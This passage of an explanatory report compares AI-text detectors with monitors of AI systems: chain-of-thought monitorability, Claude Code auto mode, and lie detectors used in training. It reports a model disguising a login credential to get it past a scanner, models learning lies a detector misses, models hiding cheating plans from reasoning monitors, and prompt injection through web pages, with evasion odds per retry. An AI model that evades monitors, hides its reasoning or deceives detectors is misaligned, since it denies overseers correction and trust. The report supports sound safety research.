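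### Claude and Gemini

There are few comparisons with other companies' models. In December 2025 OpenAI ran the tests that needed no tools on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese open models, and found that its own models tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model by then, because its full chain of thought was available.

Before Astra, controllability seems to have been higher in Claude models than in OpenAI's. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be because Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought, and judges that Astra has caught up with them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 Google DeepMind report which found that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

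These findings don't support a ranking, because the companies use different tests and disclose different things. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that every frontier developer publish four indicators: whether the model's reasoning is natural, whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

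### Training models to be easier to monitor

Two research groups have shown that developers can deliberately make models easier to monitor, at least smaller ones. Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own output. The reward depends on how much more probable an output is after its own chain of thought than on average across all the chains. For example, a chain of thought earns a high reward if its output has a probability of 0.8 after it and 0.2 on average, and no reward if the two probabilities are equal.

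The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to discourage it from developing a private code. The training does not use any monitor's verdicts, so it does not teach the model to beat a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models whose monitorability they had deliberately damaged:

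| Model and damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model trained to hide cheating on code: cheating detected | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Same model: honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 120-billion-parameter model trained to conceal product defects: deception detected | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Both models also misbehaved less often after the training. Rewarding the coding model just for longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. In a third experiment, the 120-billion-parameter model had been trained to shorten its reasoning, which made the reasoning less informative. The method recovered 56% of this loss on the science questions used for testing, 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition maths, while keeping most of the reduction in length.

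Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained models to state how added information, such as a hint or a pressure to deceive, affected their answers. They used three training methods on models with 4, 9 and 24 billion parameters and tested each trained model with three monitors. The standard score rose in all 27 combinations, and a stricter score, based on the lower limit of the detection rate, rose in 26. Gains in the standard score ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale, so training made almost no difference in some cases.

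Neither group tested a model that can, like Astra, solve many problems without written reasoning. The models in these experiments still relied on it for much of their work. Training might make a model like Astra write more, but its answers might not depend on that text. Anwar and colleagues checked for this in their experiments by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how the output changed. Training had increased the reasoning's influence on the output in the coding and product-defect experiments, but not on the safety benchmarks.

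Further training could also undo the gains, and Anwar and colleagues leave open how well the gains would survive it or attempts at evasion. Fu and colleagues didn't test their models against instructions to conceal, and their evaluation covered only intervention tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes more cautiously from Astra that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. The company is investigating monitors that read a model's internal computations and training that encourages monitorability. It says it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but the system card doesn't specify that limit.

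## What carries over to monitoring AI systems and what does not

Text detectors and monitors of AI systems both have to find a few bad cases among many harmless ones, using signs that the other side may learn to hide. But the contests over AI text depended on conditions that may not hold inside an AI company.

| Property | Detector of AI text | Monitor of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the generator | The detector's maker has none | The developer trains the model and can pause it |
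| What the watcher sees | Usually only the finished text | Actions, and often reasoning and internal computations |
| How often the evader can query | As often as a user will pay for | A few times during a task, but millions of times if verdicts feed into training |
| Who moves last | Usually the evader | The developer before release, the model during a task |
| Whether anyone is trying to evade | Anyone who uses a humanizer is | Often nobody, but this is hard to verify |
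| Cost of a false alarm | An accusation against a person | Usually a retry, a pause or a few minutes of review |

### Control and evidence

In one test, Pangram's detector at first missed most of the abstracts written by GPT 5.4, and Pangram had no say in OpenAI's release of that model. An AI developer, by contrast, can withdraw a model if it finds that its monitor is failing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, involving a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner.

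OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. To test the new safeguards, it reran some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

This incident closely resembles the contests over text in one respect. After a single rejection, the model found a way around a fixed check, much as a student rewords an essay until a detector's score drops. But the model also stated in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to circumvent the scanner, an explanation that a teacher who receives a humanized essay doesn't get.

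OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when they can read a model's reasoning, but there are exceptions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a monitor checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something dangerous. When the engineers added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the monitor did worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

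These findings are compatible because the monitors check for different things. A monitor can check whether a user authorised a command by comparing it with the request, but a model's motive may appear only in its reasoning. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

### Feedback, timing and intent

When auto mode blocks a command, it tells the agent why and lets it try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks the user to step in. The limit matters because each retry raises the chance that a disguised attempt gets through. If a monitor misses 7% of disguised attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent has a 20% chance of getting at least one past it in three tries, and a 77% chance in 20.

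A developer can also attack its own monitor before anyone else does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The monitor now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report a further round in which Apollo designed attacks to beat the stronger monitor, so the defender moved last in this exercise, whereas the evader moved last in most studies of text detectors.

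Many harmful actions by agents involve no attempt at evasion. Anthropic tuned its monitor to agents that misunderstand a task or go too far in trying to help. When it introduced auto mode, it said it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The model in OpenAI's incident falls between making an honest mistake and pursuing its own goals, because it evaded a safeguard on purpose but apparently only to finish its task. Good results against honest mistakes therefore don't show how well a monitor would catch an agent that tries to evade it.

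Outsiders can also turn a well-behaved agent against its user by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode's monitor. The testers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the newer ones might succeed more often.

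### A thousand false alarms

Suppose 10 of a million agent sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 9 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

At a university, 1,000 wrong flags could mean 1,000 students facing an accusation they can't disprove. For an AI developer, they mostly mean extra review work, which one person could finish in about four weeks at ten minutes per flag.

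A second monitor could do much of this work. Auto mode uses a fast check that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, followed by a slower check of the flagged actions only, which reduces the rate to 0.4%. The cost is that more dangerous actions get through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The table applies the same proportions to the million sessions:

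| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check | 8 | 47 | 15% |

The second row is probably optimistic. A monitor that starts with a false positive rate of 0.1% already passes the harmless cases that are easy to recognize, and the second check may also wrongly flag the harder ones that remain.

A false alarm does the least harm when the agent can try something else. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. Long tasks would be impractical if every block ended the session, but in auto mode the agent usually finds another way to proceed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily have the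 model produce a different action. False alarms do more harm when a monitor looks for misuse by customers, since the company might suspend an innocent person's account.

People may be poor at finding the few real cases. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the routine requests for permission. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Specialists reviewing flagged sessions would probably do better than people approving requests in the middle of other work, but they would still see more than 100 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

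The monitor in the example also misses one harmful session. A university can tolerate missing one AI essay in ten, but one successful act of sabotage could do more damage than all the false alarms combined. Developers therefore have reason to set a much lower threshold for flagging than universities do.

### Training a model against its monitor

An agent gets only a few attempts to evade a monitor during a task, but it could get millions during training. If developers reward a model for output that its monitor doesn't flag, the monitor has the same role as a detector used to train a humanizer. The model might learn to behave well, or to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses.

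*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which of these happens. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector that reads a language model's internal computations. The detector's verdicts then determined the rewards for answers in the remaining examples: 2 for a lie it missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught.

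If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3*p* on average. A model that lied without regard to the detector would earn more by lying than by telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies. Yet models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time, even when the detector had caught about 70% of the lies in the examples, because they had learned which lies it would miss.

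Three of the trained models show how much the conditions mattered:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the examples | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

A model trained on fixed pairs gets only two ready-made answers per question and no scores on its own attempts, so it has less chance to learn what gets past the detector. Such models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

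Honesty also depended on a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a very weak penalty, the lies all followed the same template. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

Experiments with text rewriters only partly fit this pattern. Masrour and colleagues trained a rewriter on fixed examples, and it failed to beat their detector. But the *MASH* rewriter, which learned from fixed comparisons, evaded detection 92% of the time. Avoiding reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the danger without removing it.

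Many lies from even the successful liars scored well above honest answers on the detector, though below the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but raised more false alarms, which a developer may be able to tolerate.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and simulated the human judgements. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters and some prior training in honesty, and size made no clear difference within that range. They expect lie detectors to work better on larger models, but also expect larger models to learn evasion from fewer successes, so it is uncertain which effect would be stronger in frontier models. They recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

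### Keeping pressure off the chain of thought

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers at several leading AI companies and research groups, argues for protecting a model's reasoning from training that rewards it for looking good. Under such training, a model may learn to keep a plan to cheat out of its reasoning as well as its answers. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The model's reasoning changed and no longer triggered the monitor.

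Developers can create the same pressure indirectly:

- They train a model's answers to please people, and the habit spreads to its reasoning because the same network writes both.
- They show the reasoning to the people who rate the answers, and the ratings then reward reasoning that looks good.
- They use a monitor to find and fix the training tasks that let a model cheat. Over several training runs, the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses survive.

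The paper suggests that supervising a model's reasoning might be worthwhile if it made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, so it doesn't propose an absolute ban.

Developers can also apply the pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that, in about 8% of training episodes, exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the program that computes rewards. The post argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed it. The chance of finding no affected episode among 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of the samples for another Claude model, and the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

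Ryan Greenblatt guesses in the post that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He doubts that these accidents are the main cause and suspects instead that pressure on the answers has spread to the reasoning, which is harder to prevent than a programming error.

### Spam filters and CAPTCHAs

In the older contest over spam, defenders have largely kept up. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), a regular test of email filters, Bitdefender's product missed 25 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones. Nearly ten years later, in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), the product caught 99.992% of spam and again blocked no legitimate email. Spammers had changed their methods in the meantime, so these results suggest that the filter kept pace.

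*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports on 11 products that received 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones in May 2026. Eight of them caught about 99.9% or more of the spam without blocking any legitimate email. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught only 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of legitimate email. Results for half of the products tested are private, so the published ones may be better than average.

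CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, have fared much worse. Their designers chose tasks that were easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a successful attack as early as 2003. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. Four models solved every distorted-text puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of all the puzzles in their basic form.

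Some CAPTCHAs are still hard for AI models. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), a small open model trained on CAPTCHAs beat people at choosing pictures from a grid (96% against 88%) but did much worse at finding inverted letters (52% against 94%). *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes a system that used an older Gemini model and solved 46.8% of a varied collection of CAPTCHAs. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker, since the system would get in 85% of the time on a website that allows three independent attempts.

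Designers can't simply make the puzzles harder, because people already fail some of them, and any increase in difficulty would lock out more real users. In *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten volunteers, all university students or staff, solved between 87.6% and 95.4% of the puzzles from four commercial services.

CAPTCHAs and spam filters differ mainly in what the defender relies on. A CAPTCHA works only while machines are worse than people at some task, and general progress in AI removes that gap even if nobody is trying to break CAPTCHAs. A spam filter can work even if machines write as well as people, because it can use the sender's history and users supply new examples by reporting the spam that gets through. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from late 2024, Google credited a new language model with blocking 20% more spam and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports.

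A spammer also has to keep something in the message that serves the attack, such as a link, but can put the malicious content itself outside the message. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message that arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used workplace service, and linked to a malicious page. The filter received an ordinary-looking notification from a trusted sender.

Monitoring an AI system resembles both CAPTCHAs and spam filtering. A monitor that reads the chain of thought relies partly on things a model can't do, such as controlling what it writes there or solving hard problems without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that general progress can erode those limits, as it did with CAPTCHAs. Monitoring actions is more like spam filtering, because an agent stealing data has to send it somewhere, however well it hides its reasons. Song and colleagues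 found that models passed fewer CAPTCHAs when the test checked their actions as well as their answers.

The comparison with spam is too favourable in one respect, because a spam filter can miss many messages and still be useful. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. A miss rate just under 0.1% would still let through about 14 million messages a day. Those misses also give the filter's makers many new examples to learn from, whereas serious misbehaviour by AI systems is rare and may go unreported.

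### Three views of the comparison

Tewari (2025), in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good way…*, writes that detectors are "unlikely to gain a lasting upper hand". He argues that they lag behind new models and have to be public to be useful, which helps people evade them. The first argument also applies to monitors, since a new model may misbehave in ways that existing tests don't cover. The second is weaker for monitors, because a developer can keep its monitor private. Tewari also compares training a text detector to spam filtering, a contest that defenders have not lost.

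Others point to improvements in detectors. Pangram regained its ability to detect GPT 5.4's text within about two months, and Anthropic reduced auto mode's miss rate, apparently without overfitting to the attacks it had seen. But much of this evidence comes from companies assessing their own products, and Pangram 4 still missed nearly all the text from some base models months after researchers published the weakness.

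A third view is that the comparison is misleading, because a monitor watches a model that its developer built and that usually isn't trying to evade anything. The evidence for this view was strong in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their reasoning, but Astra weakened it six months later. The developer's control over training is still a difference, but it helps only if the developer is willing to delay or withdraw a model it can't monitor well.

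The three views suggest different results by the end of 2028:

| View | Prediction for monitors | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors will lose | Miss rates rise with each generation of models, and updates undo less of the loss each time | Updates restore performance over several generations |
| Detectors will keep improving | New models and attacks cause drops that retraining reverses within months | A large drop persists through several updates |
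| The comparison misleads | Results depend mainly on how each developer trains its models and what its monitors can see | Monitoring declines equally at every developer, whatever its choices |

OpenAI's November forecast that scaling will make chains of thought harder to monitor supports the first prediction for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Auto mode's results support the second for monitors of actions, at least over one round. To test the predictions properly, developers would need to publish miss rates at a fixed false positive rate, measured against attackers who have had time to adapt to the latest monitor. Testing the third prediction would also require the same tests at several companies.
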